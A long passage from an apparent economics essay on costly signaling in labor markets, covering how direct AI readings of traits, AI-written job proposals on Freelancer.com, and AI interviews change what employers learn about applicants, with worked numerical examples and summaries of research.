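If high types were studying to prove themselves, direct reading eliminates that waste and raises their payoff by 0.5. Low types' payoff doesn't change, since employers already knew who they were, so the average rises by 0.2. But if everyone was pooled, direct reading only moves money from low types to high types. High types gain 0.6 each and low types lose 0.4 each. Because there are more low types, the gains and losses cancel and the average stays at 1.4.

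In a pooled market, a reading that takes real resources to produce becomes another costly signal and makes workers poorer on average. Suppose each reading uses up resources worth 0.5 and applicants pay for their own. The first high type to buy one nets 1.5 instead of 1.4. As more high types buy readings, the wage for everyone else falls towards 1, and average net pay ends up at 1.2, the same as if high types had gone to school.

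Something like Hanson's proposal happened in Norway in 2001, when tax records became easily accessible online and everyone could see everyone else's income. *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being* (2020) reports that the gap in happiness between richer and poorer people grew by 29% and the gap in life satisfaction by 21%. These figures don't show whether Norwegians also spent less on showing off, but they suggest that transparency affected richer and poorer people differently, apart from any such saving.

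In the example so far, a worker produces the same amount wherever they work. In practice, an employer who knows a worker's type can give them suitable equipment, training or responsibility. Frankel and Kartik model this by letting the employer choose how much to invest in each worker after hiring them, where investment raises output more for higher types. In one version of their model, a worker's output net of that investment equals the square of their type if the employer knows it, and the square of the average type if the employer doesn't.

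With types of 1 and 2 in the same proportions, a perfect reading gives net output of 1 for low types and 4 for high types, or 2.2 on average. Under pooling, employers invest as if everyone were of type 1.4, and the average is 1.96. The reading now adds 0.24 per person, or 12%, even though nobody was signaling before. In this version, the percentage gain is always the variance of types divided by the square of their mean, so it is tiny when workers are very similar. High types still gain at low types' expense, but they now gain more than low types lose, so there is enough to compensate the losers.

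Education reveals the same information but costs much more. A low type would now gain 3 by passing as a high type, so high types must study enough to deter low types from imitating them. With the old cost ratio, that costs each high type 1.5 and lowers the average to 1.6, well below pooling. Frankel and Kartik find that separation through signaling beats pooling only if types differ enough, or if high types have a large enough cost advantage. When net output rises with the square of type and σ, which measures that advantage, is 2, signaling beats pooling only if the standard deviation of types exceeds their mean. A free reading beats pooling in this setting whenever types differ at all.

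### How much signaling wastes

Frankel and Kartik's waste ratio, β/(β + σ), is the share of the prize that someone who now signals for it would save if a perfect, free reading replaced the signal. If β is 1, the prize is proportional to perceived type, and if β is 2, doubling perceived type quadruples the prize. If σ is 1, doubling a person's type halves the cost of any given signal. In the textbook case, both are 1, which gives the 50% figure.

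The formula comes from adding up the costs of small steps. A person of type *t* could pass for a slightly higher type by signaling a little more. In equilibrium, the extra cost to them equals the extra reward, which is β*t*<sup>β−1</sup> per unit of type. The same step costs a person of a higher type θ only (*t*/θ)<sup>σ</sup> as much. For that person, the steps from zero to θ cost θ<sup>β</sup> × β/(β + σ) in total, a fixed share of the reward θ<sup>β</sup>. Steeper rewards raise that share because more people want to pass for someone better, and a larger cost advantage lowers it. With β at 2 and σ between 1 and 3, signaling wastes between 40% and 67% of the reward.

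Waste is greater in contests. Frankel and Kartik consider contests for a single prize, such as a job or a college place, that goes to whoever seems best. If types are spread evenly over a range and σ is 1, the wasted share is (*N* − 1)/*N* for *N* candidates, which is half with two candidates, 90% with ten and 99% with a hundred. Extra prizes reduce waste, but extra candidates increase it because only the very best have much chance of winning, so small differences in perceived type matter more. Candidates in a very large field each spend little on average but together spend nearly the full value of the prizes.

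A perfect reading would therefore prevent the most waste in crowded contests. An imperfect one would probably fall short there, because picking one winner from a hundred means comparing several people who are nearly equal. Even with a correlation of 0.9 between score and trait, nearly a third of the people an employer picks as its top 10% don't belong there. Candidates whom the reading cannot distinguish would still have a reason to signal. A reading also prevents less waste where people learn something useful while signaling, because the waste ratio counts only the wasteful part.

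The formula does not include the shares of high and low types. In the two-type example, too, a high type needs one unit of education to separate whether low types make up 60% of applicants or 1%. If an AI system convinced everyone in advance that an applicant was 99% likely to be a high type, that applicant would still have to get the full unit in a fully separating equilibrium, and would be excused from it only at 100%. If people behaved this way, an imperfect reading would eliminate almost none of the signaling, however accurate it was. Few people would find that believable, and economists have long treated it as a defect of the theory.

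### Imperfect readings

Daley and Green (2014), in *Market signaling with grades*, offer a way to resolve this paradox. In their model, employers see both the costly signal and a "grade", meaning any noisy evidence correlated with a person's type. The person chooses how much to signal based partly on what the grade is likely to show. They find that if the grade is informative enough relative to the difference in signaling costs between types, full separation is no longer a reasonable prediction.

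Suppose all high types buy one unit of education, so an employer who meets someone with 0.95 units is supposed to conclude that they are a low type. High types have more reason than low types to risk stopping at 0.95, because the grade will probably reveal which type they are. A sensible employer would therefore treat the person with 0.95 units as a high type. The requirement then falls, and it keeps falling until low types also find it worth meeting.

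The following results apply this reasoning to the two-type example, with 40% high types and a free reading that classifies the same percentage of each type correctly. Low types net 1 in every row, although some of them now study too.

| Workers classified correctly | Correlation of reading with type | Education a high type gets | High type's net pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.39 | 1 | 1.50 |
| 80% | 0.59 | 0.53 | 1.56 |
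| 90% | 0.79 | 0.24 | 1.74 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.12 | 1.86 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.97 |

If the AI's reading is less than about 72% accurate, it changes nothing, because education already identifies everyone. Above that, education falls quickly. If high types were more common, education could disappear. Nobody would study if the reading were 90% accurate and at least 64% of people were high types.

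Most of the correlations researchers have found for AI personality readings, 0.2 to 0.6, would fall in the top two rows. The threshold depends on the invented cost ratio, so it is weak evidence about any real market. But a reading can be informative and still leave people signaling exactly as much as before.

The example also shows that direct reading can displace a more accurate signal. When everyone relied on education, employers identified every worker's type. With the 90% reading, about 38% of low types get the same 0.24 units of education as high types, and employers sometimes pay them as if they were high types. Employers therefore know less about workers than before, but high types are better off because they save more on education than they lose through these errors.

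*Security Design with Ratings* (Daley, Green and Vanasco, 2020) finds a similar trade-off in finance. A bank that sells loans to investors can show confidence in them by keeping some of the risk, which is costly because the bank could use the money elsewhere. Informative credit ratings let banks rely less on this signal and sell more of their loans, but prices become less informative. In the labor market, a similar loss of information would cancel part of the saving from less signaling where knowing people's types improves matching.

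Green used car warranties as an example in Kellogg Insight, a Northwestern University business magazine. Reviewers gave Hyundai's and Honda's latest cars similar reliability ratings, but Hyundai offered a much better warranty because Honda already had the better reputation and less need to prove its cars' quality. The example fits the model, but a generous warranty might also be a less popular brand's way of lowering its price.

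### When everyone still gets the degree

Every employer sees the same grade in Daley and Green's model. Kurlat and Scheuer instead let firms differ in how well they assess applicants, which is closer to a labor market where only some employers have good AI systems. In their model, each firm hires one worker, so the best-informed firms can't hire everybody.

When the only errors are *false positives*, firms recognize every high type but mistake some low types for high ones. In the two-type example, a high type who studies nets 1.5, so they are willing to skip school for a guaranteed job at 1.5. A firm that offers 1.5 to people without education breaks even when half the people it accepts are high types. Firms with more accurate readings accept a larger share of high types and make a profit. Less accurate firms either require education and pay 2, or hire people without it at 1. Some high types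 therefore skip education and work for the more accurate firms while others study, and both groups net 1.5.

As firms' assessments improve, more high types skip education, so direct information partly replaces signaling. But Kurlat and Scheuer prove that in the false-positive case, there is also an equilibrium in which every high type gets a degree. Only low types then apply without one. If a firm recruits among them, anyone it judges to be a high type is a mistake, so its expertise is useless. Firms therefore have no reason to recruit there, and high types have no reason to skip the degree.

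Better readings make the bad equilibrium much easier to escape, but only perfect readings rule it out. Suppose a firm mistakes 10% of low types for high types and offers a wage of 1.5. It breaks even once high types make up about 9% of applicants without degrees. That threshold falls to about 1% if the firm mistakes 1% of low types, and rises to about 23% if it mistakes 30%. A firm that never made mistakes could ignore the mix of applicants, because anyone it accepted would be a high type.

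This gives Hanson's inertia a precise form. Universal signaling can persist in the model even though everyone is rational and nobody is attached to tradition. In their 2017 version, Kurlat and Scheuer show that every equilibrium with less signaling leaves some people better off than universal signaling does and nobody worse off. They call the persistence of universal signaling a coordination failure. Each firm in the model is too small to change what applicants expect. A large employer might be able to change this by publicly promising to hire based on readings, then doing so often enough that applicants believe the promise.

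When firms make the opposite error, *false negatives*, they recognize all low types but miss some high types, and some high types are easier to recognize than others. High types whom many firms can identify skip education and earn their full value of 2. Those whom fewer firms can identify also skip it but earn less, because some of the firms that hire them can't distinguish them from low types. The high types who are hardest to recognize get degrees. Two people of equal ability and education can therefore earn different wages because one is easier to read. With AI, the person who is harder to read might be someone with few records or an unusual writing style.

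Kurlat and Scheuer also ask whether firms in the false-positive case invest the right amount in assessing applicants. When some high types still signal, the social value of a small improvement in a firm's assessments equals the private value multiplied by two numbers. The first is the ratio of high types' to low types' signaling costs, which is 0.5 in the example. The second measures how strongly the share of high types who skip school responds to demand for workers, and it is always above 1. Firms in the example therefore invest too little if the second number is above 2 and too much if it is below 2. Once no high type signals, further improvements have no social value in the model, but each firm still profits from choosing better than its rivals. An AI assessment industry could therefore keep growing well after it had stopped saving anyone the cost of a degree, although the extra accuracy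 would have some value through better matching.

### Caplan's reply

In a 2010 post for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that signaling costs are especially hard to eliminate, because when a signal becomes easier to send, people send more of it or find another one. If students could download perfect Latin from a computer, employers would stop being impressed by good grades in Latin, and students would turn to subjects that were still hard. Schools would help by inventing new requirements. Similarly, if industry learned to make cheap gold and diamonds, couples would choose engagement rings made of something else, because a ring has to be expensive to discourage the insincere.

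Theory supports much of Caplan's argument. In Frankel and Kartik's model, people send more of a signal when it becomes easier to send, and a signal that becomes equally easy for all types, as Latin would if anyone could download it, no longer distinguishes them. Caplan's examples involve signals that become easier to produce, whereas direct reading makes signals less valuable. An employer who could read ability perfectly would pay nothing extra for Latin, or for whatever replaced it, as a sign of ability. If the reading is imperfect, people still have a smaller incentive to signal, and Caplan's argument applies to it.

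Some signals are also cheaper than Caplan's argument suggests, even without direct reading. One reader of his post proposed an engagement contract with severe penalties for divorce. Suppose a sincere partner expects a 5% chance of paying the penalty and an insincere one a 50% chance. The penalty then costs the sincere partner a tenth as much, on average, as it costs the insincere one. By the same arithmetic as in the education example, the sincere partner gives up about a tenth of what is at stake, instead of half. Frankel and Kartik make the same point about exams, which would waste less if they magnified the advantage of able students. (An engagement ring can also help create a commitment, so reading a partner's intentions would not make it pointless.)

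Whether schools would invent new hoops seems to depend partly on competition. *Signaling Design* (2025) models a school with a monopoly as giving everyone the same result regardless of effort, so students waste no effort and the school captures the gains through its fees. When schools compete for high types, they offer more informative assessments, which lead students to waste more effort. Caplan's prediction fits this competitive case. Competition also lets students keep more of the gains, but it reduces overall welfare unless the market has frictions.

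This result seems to conflict with Green's remark to Kellogg Insight that students at business schools which hide grades will spend more on other ways to stand out, but the two models treat grades differently. In *Signaling Design*, students work for the grade, so a more informative grade rewards effort more. In Daley and Green's model, the grade is outside evidence of ability, and students rely on it instead of working for other signals. An AI reading could work like either kind of grade. It can replace effort if people can't do much to change their scores, but if they can raise their scores by spending years building the right record, the reading itself becomes one of Caplan's hoops.

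Signals can also lose value without being replaced. A study of nearly 50,000 freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork from 2021 to early 2026, described in UCLA Anderson Review, suggests that if generative AI makes workers more interchangeable, those with stronger signals of skill may lose part of their advantage. In the two-type example, suppose AI tools raised a low type's output from 1 to 1.6 and left a high type's at 2. The gain from being recognized as a high type would fall from 1 to 0.4, and high types would spend 0.2 on education instead of 0.5. They would have no reason to make up the difference with another signal, because employers would gain less from telling workers apart.

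Costly signaling is most likely to shift to another trait when employers care about something the reading doesn't cover. If a system measured ability well but reliability badly, applicants would have less reason to prove their ability but just as much reason to prove their reliability. A degree that signaled both could then remain useful solely as evidence of reliability.

There is some evidence that employers treat information and signals as substitutes, though it comes from a case where employers lost information rather than gained it. Many American states have restricted employers' use of credit reports, which provide information about applicants without any special effort by applicants. In *No More Credit Score*, Clifford and Shoag (2016) studied these bans using credit records, employment data and a large database of job advertisements. They found that employment rose among people living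 in the areas with the lowest credit scores. They also found that employers began to ask for more education and experience, and that outcomes became relatively worse for Black workers, people under 22 and people with middling to low credit scores.

Employers who ask for more education after losing one source of information might ask for less after gaining a better one, but the evidence doesn't establish this. Employers could be quicker to add requirements than to drop them, and a credit report is a crude guide to how someone will work. *Unintended Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans for Labor Markets* reports that vacancies fell by 5.5% in the occupations the bans covered, relative to exempt occupations in the same county and national trends for the same occupation. Some employers seem to have responded to knowing less about applicants by advertising fewer jobs, an effect that a comparison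 of signaling expenses alone would miss.

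## What happened when AI made written applications cheap

Credit-check bans took information away from employers but left applicants' signals alone. On Freelancer.com, a large online marketplace for short remote jobs, AI changed one of those signals, the written proposal. Employers still received a proposal with every application, but workers could now produce a convincing one with almost no effort. This is probably the best-documented case of a costly signal losing its value, because the platform records how long workers spend on each application, what they write, who gets the job and how the work turns out.

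An employer on the platform posts a job, and workers bid a price and send a short proposal that serves as a cover letter. Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets between $30 and $250, posted from January 2021 to July 2024. They split the data at the release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022.

### A minute and a half of effort

Galdin and Silbert measured how well workers tailored their proposals by having one of Meta's Llama models grade each proposal on nine criteria, with 0, 1 or 2 points for each. Five criteria concern the particular job, such as whether the worker has read the details and understands how complex the task is. The other four are generic, such as clear English and a professional tone. The job-specific criteria count double, and a proposal that nearly copies another by the same worker gets zero on them. After rescaling,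 scores run from 0 to 18. On a small sample that people also graded, the model's scores differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers' scores differed from each other.

Before ChatGPT, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored to the job improved a worker's chance of getting it as much as cutting the bid by $26 (the average bid was $149). Good English and relevant skills, which the generic criteria measured, had no detectable effect on whom employers chose.

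Employers couldn't see how long workers spent on an application, so they valued tailored proposals as evidence of effort. Galdin and Silbert measured the time between when a worker first opened a job post and when they applied. The same worker wrote more tailored proposals when they took longer, and hired workers who had taken longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

The average worker spent under a minute and a half on an application, but even that little time can separate better workers from worse ones. Each job drew 29 applications on average and the employer hired at most one person, so the average application had at best about a 3% chance of success. Winning bids averaged $113, so an application brought in less than $4 on average, before subtracting the cost of doing the work. An extra minute per application is therefore a noticeable burden, and Spence's mechanism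 works as long as that burden is smaller for better workers.

### After ChatGPT

In April 2023, Freelancer.com introduced a tool that writes a proposal from the job post and the worker's profile with one click. Proposals written with it later averaged 11.9 for tailoring, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. The table gives Galdin and Silbert's comparison of the earlier market with jobs posted after March 26, 2024. The reputation score is the platform's measure of a worker's record there.

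| | Before ChatGPT | After March 26, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Bid cut that helps as much as one standard deviation more tailoring | $26 | $15 |
| Bid cut that helps as much as a reputation score one standard deviation higher | $28 | $46 |
| Change in chance of a five-star finish per extra point of tailoring | +1.7 percentage points | None detected |
| Change in that chance when time spent applying doubles | +3.5 percentage points | +3.2 percentage points |

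Workers who took more time over their proposals still did better work, but employers could no longer identify them from what they wrote. Among proposals written with the platform's tool, the ones that took longer scored lower for tailoring. Scores varied more after ChatGPT than before, but the differences had much less to do with effort.

The rise in the average score suggests that employers hadn't simply found a better way to judge ability. If they had, workers would have had less reason to tailor their proposals. The Freelancer.com case is therefore good evidence of what employers do when a signal stops working, but much weaker evidence of whether they would give up a signal that still works because direct reading gave them something better.

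### A simulated market without proposals

The comparison doesn't show which workers lost out, and a lot else changed over the same period. For example, applications per job more than doubled, and AI changed how people write code. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a structural model, a set of equations describing how workers and employers make decisions. They estimated the unknown quantities using only data from before ChatGPT, because their method requires a market in which signaling works.

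Each worker in the model has an ability and a lowest price they would accept for the job. The worker chooses a bid and how much effort to put into the proposal, and putting in effort is easier for more able workers. Employers see the bid, the worker's record and the proposal, which reflects effort imperfectly.

The researchers then infer each worker's lowest acceptable price and ability from what the worker did. A higher bid pays more but wins less often. Because the researchers can estimate how much less often from the data, they can use the bid a worker chose to work out the lowest price the worker would have accepted. They can also estimate how much the chance of winning rises with effort, so they infer that someone who puts in a lot of effort finds it easy. In the model, that person has high ability.

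The estimated correlation between tailoring and ability is 0.55, so tailoring accounts for about 30% of the variation in ability (0.55 squared). A worker's reputation, country and speed in responding to the post together account for only about 3%. Employers would pay $52 more for a worker one standard deviation higher in ability.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated the same market with no proposals, so that workers could compete only on price and record. Employers in the simulation hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fall by 5%, and the total gains to workers and employers fall by 1%. Able workers lose partly because employers can't recognize them. They also tend to want slightly more money, which makes it harder for them to compete on price.

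These estimates compare the market before ChatGPT with a simulated version of it, so nobody observed the best workers losing a fifth of their jobs. The simulation also removes proposals completely, whereas employers in 2024 still gave them some weight. "Ability" here means whatever makes it easier for a worker to put effort into a proposal, so an excellent programmer who hates writing applications would count as less able. Since the model estimates ability from effort, and effort produces tailoring, some correlation between tailoring and ability is built in. The link between tailoring and five-star ratings is more independent evidence that proposals were informative.

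### What employers looked at instead

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) studied the introduction of the same writing tool, using 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs between January and September 2023. Only workers on certain paid plans could use the tool, so the study could use a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change among workers who gained access with the change among those who didn't. Anything that affects both groups equally cancels out. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month earlier, so the method relies on GPT-4's effects having settled by the time the tool appeared.

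They measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a proposal shared with the job post. Access to the tool raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and using it raised tailoring by 1.31. The gains were largest for workers who had previously tailored their proposals the least. Access also seemed to raise the chance of a callback (a private message from the employer) by 5.2%, but that estimate did not hold up well under other assumptions.

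After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%. This is a before-and-after figure for the whole market, with no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed. But the correlation fell within the first month, which suggests the tool was a cause. It also fell more among employers who had recently hired for similar work, perhaps because they knew what proposals used to look like. Workers who wrote their own proposals were affected too, since employers couldn't tell who had used the tool.

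Meanwhile, the correlation between callbacks and reputation scores rose by 22%. Galdin and Silbert found a similar shift, with the value of a better reputation rising from $28 to $46. Employers had good reason to turn to work histories, which take real jobs and customers to build. But newcomers don't have them, and they were sending a growing share of applications. In Galdin and Silbert's data, workers who had never been hired on the platform sent 13% of applications before ChatGPT and 21% afterwards.

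Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring, job completion, bids or wages. The hiring result is roughly consistent with the simulation, in which total hiring fell by only 1.5%. The simulation's large effects were on who got the jobs, which totals don't show. Its 5% fall in wages is harder to reconcile with their result. But they followed the market for only five months after the launch, when workers were using the tool for about a sixth of applications, and they call the finding preliminary.

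Effort spent on editing may still have helped some workers get offers, though most submitted the AI's draft with little or no editing. When a worker spent one standard deviation longer than usual on editing, their chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, about two-thirds of the average offer rate for AI-assisted applications. But workers may edit more when a job suits them, so the editing itself may not be what helped.

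### When AI help makes applications more informative

AI help doesn't necessarily make applications less informative. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) models the quality of a pitch as depending on the applicant's expertise, effort, luck and the boost from AI. In the model, employers know that applicants can use AI but not how much it helped each one. AI's effect on screening accuracy depends on whether it gives experts a bigger boost than non-experts.

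Suppose, as an invented example, that luck varies as much as expertise and the boost from AI varies half as much. From pitches, an employer can then explain this share of the variation in expertise:

| Correlation between expertise and AI boost | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| No AI | 50% |
| −0.5 (non-experts gain more) | 32% |
| 0 | 44% |
| 0.5 (experts gain more) | 57% |

Accuracy falls even when the boost is unrelated to expertise, because the boost adds another source of noise for the employer. In this example, AI improves accuracy once the correlation between the boost and expertise is above about 0.22.

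Cowgill and colleagues tested the idea by having job candidates and entrepreneurs write pitches with and without ChatGPT. Employers and investors judged how expert the writers were, and the researchers compared these judgments with the writers' known backgrounds. Access to ChatGPT increased the evaluators' errors by 4–9% overall. It appeared to help non-experts slightly more than experts, though that difference falls just short of statistical significance. Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, ChatGPT helped experts more than non-experts, and evaluators became more accurate. Evaluators may previously have missed these experts' knowledge because of their poor English.

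The Freelancer.com tool helped workers most if they had previously tailored their applications least, which resembles the −0.5 row. A different tool or group of applicants could produce the opposite result.

### A higher standard

When AI makes able applicants easier to imitate, they have to meet a higher standard, so they can end up worse off even when AI saves them effort too. Vaccari distinguishes *artifacts*, such as cover letters, from *hard signals*, such as supervised work trials, which AI can't easily replace.

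In the two-type example, suppose the signal is a written application, and AI cuts the cost of a unit from 1 to 0.45 for low types and from 0.5 to 0.35 for high types, including the price of the tool. Deterring low types now takes 2.2 units instead of 1, so the high type's total cost rises from 0.5 to 0.78, even though each unit costs them 30% less. A company that sells such a tool can profit from making it better for weaker applicants, because stronger applicants then have to buy more help to stay ahead.

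A work trial can reverse this. Consider an example where a unit of trial costs low types 1 and high types 0.2. If the employer has time to supervise a full unit, high types can prove themselves for 0.2 without polishing the application. If the employer has time for only half a unit, high types must make up the rest with the written application, and their total cost is 0.49. But more supervised testing doesn't always leave employers better informed. In Vaccari's model, a provider may respond to more testing by selling to weaker applicants instead of stronger ones, which can make the two groups harder to tell apart.

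Hiring professionals seem to be moving towards signals that AI can't easily produce. *Four Years of GenAI* (2026) found that only 27% of survey respondents were confident that their methods identify genuine skill. Interviews were shifting towards tasks that AI does little to help with, and some participants said a candidate's explanation of their own work was "hard to fake, even with AI assistance".

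How well this works depends on the task. *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) distinguishes creative effort, which is more productive for people with expertise, from mechanistic effort, which means following known procedures. A test separates candidates as long as creative effort is worthwhile. Once AI makes mechanistic effort productive enough, everyone relies on it and scores no longer depend on ability. In code from machine-learning competitions on Kaggle, stronger contestants used more creative techniques than weaker ones but about as many mechanistic ones. Those competitions took place before ChatGPT, so they can't show whether AI makes scores stop depending on ability. The model also assumes that AI can't do the creative part. That assumption becomes less safe as AI improves, so employers may have to keep finding new tasks.

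### The evaluation bottleneck

Employers can't give everyone a work trial. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin says employers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes. *Can labor markets function in the age of AI?* (2026), by Itai Ashlagi, Ramesh Johari, Jon Kleinberg and Anushka Murthy, models how a firm chooses whom to evaluate. According to a Chinese account by 冷眸, *AI时代的劳动力市场，还能正常运转吗？* (2026), the firm sees each applicant's experience and a noisy application, and has to pay for a full evaluation before it can hire anyone. The model assumes that AI makes applications noisier and evaluation more expensive. The second assumption may not hold everywhere, since AI can also help firms process applications.

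As applications become noisier, a rational firm gives them less weight and relies more on the average quality of people with the same experience. Inexperienced applicants who would be good at the job lose the most, because they need individual evidence to overcome their group's low average. Applicants who would be bad at the job can gain, since a weak application counts against them less.

An invented example shows how this can shut newcomers out. Suppose a full evaluation costs the firm $3,000, and a good match is worth $10,000 each to the firm and the worker. The firm will evaluate someone only if the chance of a good match is at least 30%. If the worker's gain counts too, an evaluation is worthwhile at 15%. Suppose 20% of inexperienced applicants are good matches, and strong applications are four times as common among good matches as among the others. A strong application then raises the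 chance to 50%, and the firm evaluates the applicant. If AI makes strong applications only 1.5 times as common among good matches, a strong application raises the chance only to 27%, and the firm evaluates no inexperienced applicants. It would still evaluate experienced applicants if 40% of them were good matches, whatever their applications looked like.

Ashlagi and his co-authors propose adding a cheap intermediate assessment, such as a short work sample. In the same example, suppose 80% of good matches and 30% of other applicants pass it. Even if written applications are useless, an inexperienced applicant who passes has a 40% chance of being a good match, so the firm will pay for the full evaluation. The firm would gain from testing inexperienced applicants as long as the test cost less than $400 per applicant.

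Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, reach a similar conclusion about work histories without assuming that applications become noisier. Applicants in their model differ in how easily they can make their materials look good. As these differences grow, the socially best hiring rule approaches one that ignores the materials and selects on observable qualifications alone. They assume that, among people with the same qualifications, skill at polishing materials is unrelated to hidden ability. Cowgill and colleagues' experiments suggest that the two could instead be positively or negatively correlated.

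Qian and Yu propose hiring the people with the best records outright and letting some of the others try to qualify through a demanding written application. They also show that useless requirements might survive because an employer who ignores the burden on applicants has no reason to drop a requirement that no longer affects who gets hired. In one of their examples, the burden of meeting such a requirement cancels nearly all of the job's value to the people hired.

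### Why lost signals make direct reading more attractive

One response is to add a monetary cost to applying. LaMontagne's *Can Costly Signals Fix Hiring?* describes two field experiments in which job seekers could pay to signal their interest and availability. A fee can discourage people who don't much want the job, but it is a poor signal of ability because able and less able applicants pay the same amount.

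Employers who want to know about applicants' ability then need other evidence. In Cowgill and colleagues' experiments, evaluators' demand for costlier evidence, such as background investigations, rose by about 6–9% when applicants could use ChatGPT. Direct reading might supply such evidence more cheaply, and it wouldn't have to be very accurate. The intermediate test in the example above has a correlation of only about 0.41 with being a good match. Some AI personality readings correlate about that strongly with people's self-reports, although predicting who will be good at a job is a different task.

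When written applications stop signaling ability, a less accurate direct reading can still be useful. Before ChatGPT, the alternative to a reading on Freelancer.com was a proposal, and proposals correlated 0.55 with estimated ability. If proposals became useless, the alternatives would be reputation and the other visible characteristics, which explain 3% of the variation, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.17. An employer might then pay for a reading that would have added little in 2021.

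But AI would have to read traits from something other than the written application. An AI system that graded proposals would have the same easily produced text that human employers could not use to tell applicants apart, and applicants could tune their writing to score well. Past work is better evidence, but relying on it would again leave out newcomers. To help them, a system would need data they can supply without having held a job, such as answers in an AI interview.

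Able workers may want direct reading more than employers do. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, employers as a group gained very slightly when proposals disappeared, because lower wages made up for worse hires. A single employer who could recognize ability would still benefit, since a worker at the 80th percentile is worth $97 more to employers than one at the 20th. But the most able workers lost the most jobs in the simulation, which gives them a strong reason to volunteer for any assessment that employers would believe.

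## AI interviews and algorithmic selection in hiring

When written applications no longer show who is able, employers can still interview applicants, and AI makes interviews much cheaper. Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, polled 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries. According to Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026), 52% of employers in the poll already use structured AI interviews, in which applicants answer a similar set of questions.

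An AI system can ask the interview questions, score the answers or decide whom to hire. A system that asks questions well may still score the answers poorly, so evidence about one task is weak evidence about the others.

### Job tests and résumé screeners

Employers used algorithms to select workers well before AI could hold a conversation. Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied job tests that gave managers a score for each applicant but let them ignore it. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports that managers who overrode the score hired people who left sooner than those the algorithm would have selected. This is a reason not to assume that human judgment improves on a score, although a manager might knowingly accept a shorter stay from a more productive worker.

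Later studies examined résumé screening. Li, Raymond and Bergman simulated how different algorithms would have handled past job applications. Avery, Ip and colleagues' *A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026) reports that the algorithms would have picked applicants with higher hiring potential than those recruiters chose. Li, Raymond and Bergman had to estimate how some applicants would have done, because recruiters had never interviewed them. Cowgill found in 2020 that a machine-learning screener chose better than human reviewers and selected more candidates with nontraditional backgrounds for interviews.

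These screeners worked from documents that recruiters already had, whereas an interview produces new evidence.

### An AI interviewer with human judges

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) tested AI as an interviewer with about 70,000 applicants for real customer-service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to a human recruiter or an AI voice agent, and let a third group choose between the two. Human recruiters then evaluated each applicant's interview and standardized test result and decided who got an offer.

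Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to get an offer than those interviewed by humans, 18% more likely to start the job, and 17% more likely to be working there 30 days later. Most of the recruiting firm's staff had predicted that AI would do no better than human interviewers. Jabarian and Henkel found no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

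The retention figure covers all applicants, including those who never got an offer, so it rises whenever the firm hires more people. Since 18% more people started and 17% more were still there after a month, the AI-interviewed hires must have left at about the same rate as the others. Chicago Booth also says that, among people who started, those interviewed by AI were 6% more likely to stay for 30 days, which is hard to reconcile with the other two figures unless it comes from a different sample. Either way, the gain came mostly from hiring more people, and much less from keeping each of them longer.

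Stable productivity is weak evidence that the recruiters chose better rather than just accepting more applicants. When a firm hires more people from the same pool, the extra hires should be slightly weaker, but the average barely changes. If a firm that used to take the top 10% of scorers takes the top 11.2% instead, their average score falls by only about 0.05 standard deviations, and their average ability by less than that. Few experiments could detect such a small change in productivity.

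The two groups may also have competed for the same vacancies. If so, some of the extra offers to AI-interviewed applicants would otherwise have gone to applicants interviewed by humans, and a firm that switched entirely to AI would see a smaller increase in hiring.

Jabarian and Henkel attribute the gain to what they call *controlled variance*, meaning that the AI's interviews were more consistent than the recruiters' but still responded to what each applicant said. When recruiters interview in their own ways, some of the difference between two applicants' interviews comes from the recruiters. For example, one recruiter asks how the applicant would handle an angry customer, and another forgets to. *When Consistency Beats Intelligence*, a summary of a January 2026 version of the study, says that all the interviewers worked from guidelines with 14 topics. On average, the AI covered 45% of the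 topics and the recruiters covered 38%. The AI also kept closer to the intended order.

This kind of consistency makes interviews more precise, which raises their validity only up to a point. In a hypothetical case, applicants' answers in a perfectly consistent interview correlate 0.5 with their job performance. If differences between recruiters account for 30% of the variation in interviews, the correlation drops to 0.42. If the AI cuts that share to 10%, the correlation is 0.47. That gain is useful to a firm with thousands of applicants, but it would still be hard to judge anyone's character from the interview. The evidence that consistency led to the extra offers is also weaker than the evidence for the extra offers themselves, because Jabarian and Henkel randomized the interviewer and not the consistency of the questions.

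In this experiment, the AI collected answers and people evaluated them. The experiment therefore supports AI as a cheaper means of screening, but it did not test whether AI can read honesty or ability directly. Customer service may also be an unusually good setting for AI interviews, since much of the job is talking clearly to strangers. Jabarian told Chicago Booth that current voice AI is probably best suited to structured jobs with many applicants.

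AI interviews may save less than they appear to. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical glitches disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews and that recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interview notes. Applicants found the AI less natural, but the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025) reports that they rated AI and human interviews similarly and were about as likely to accept an offer after either.

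### AI interviews compared with résumés

Aka and colleagues compared AI interviews with résumé screening on micro1, a recruitment platform that two of them are affiliated with. The AI conducts a 30-to-40-minute interview that adapts to the applicant's answers and includes a short coding task for technical jobs. It then rates each skill on a four-step scale from "Not Familiar" to "Senior".

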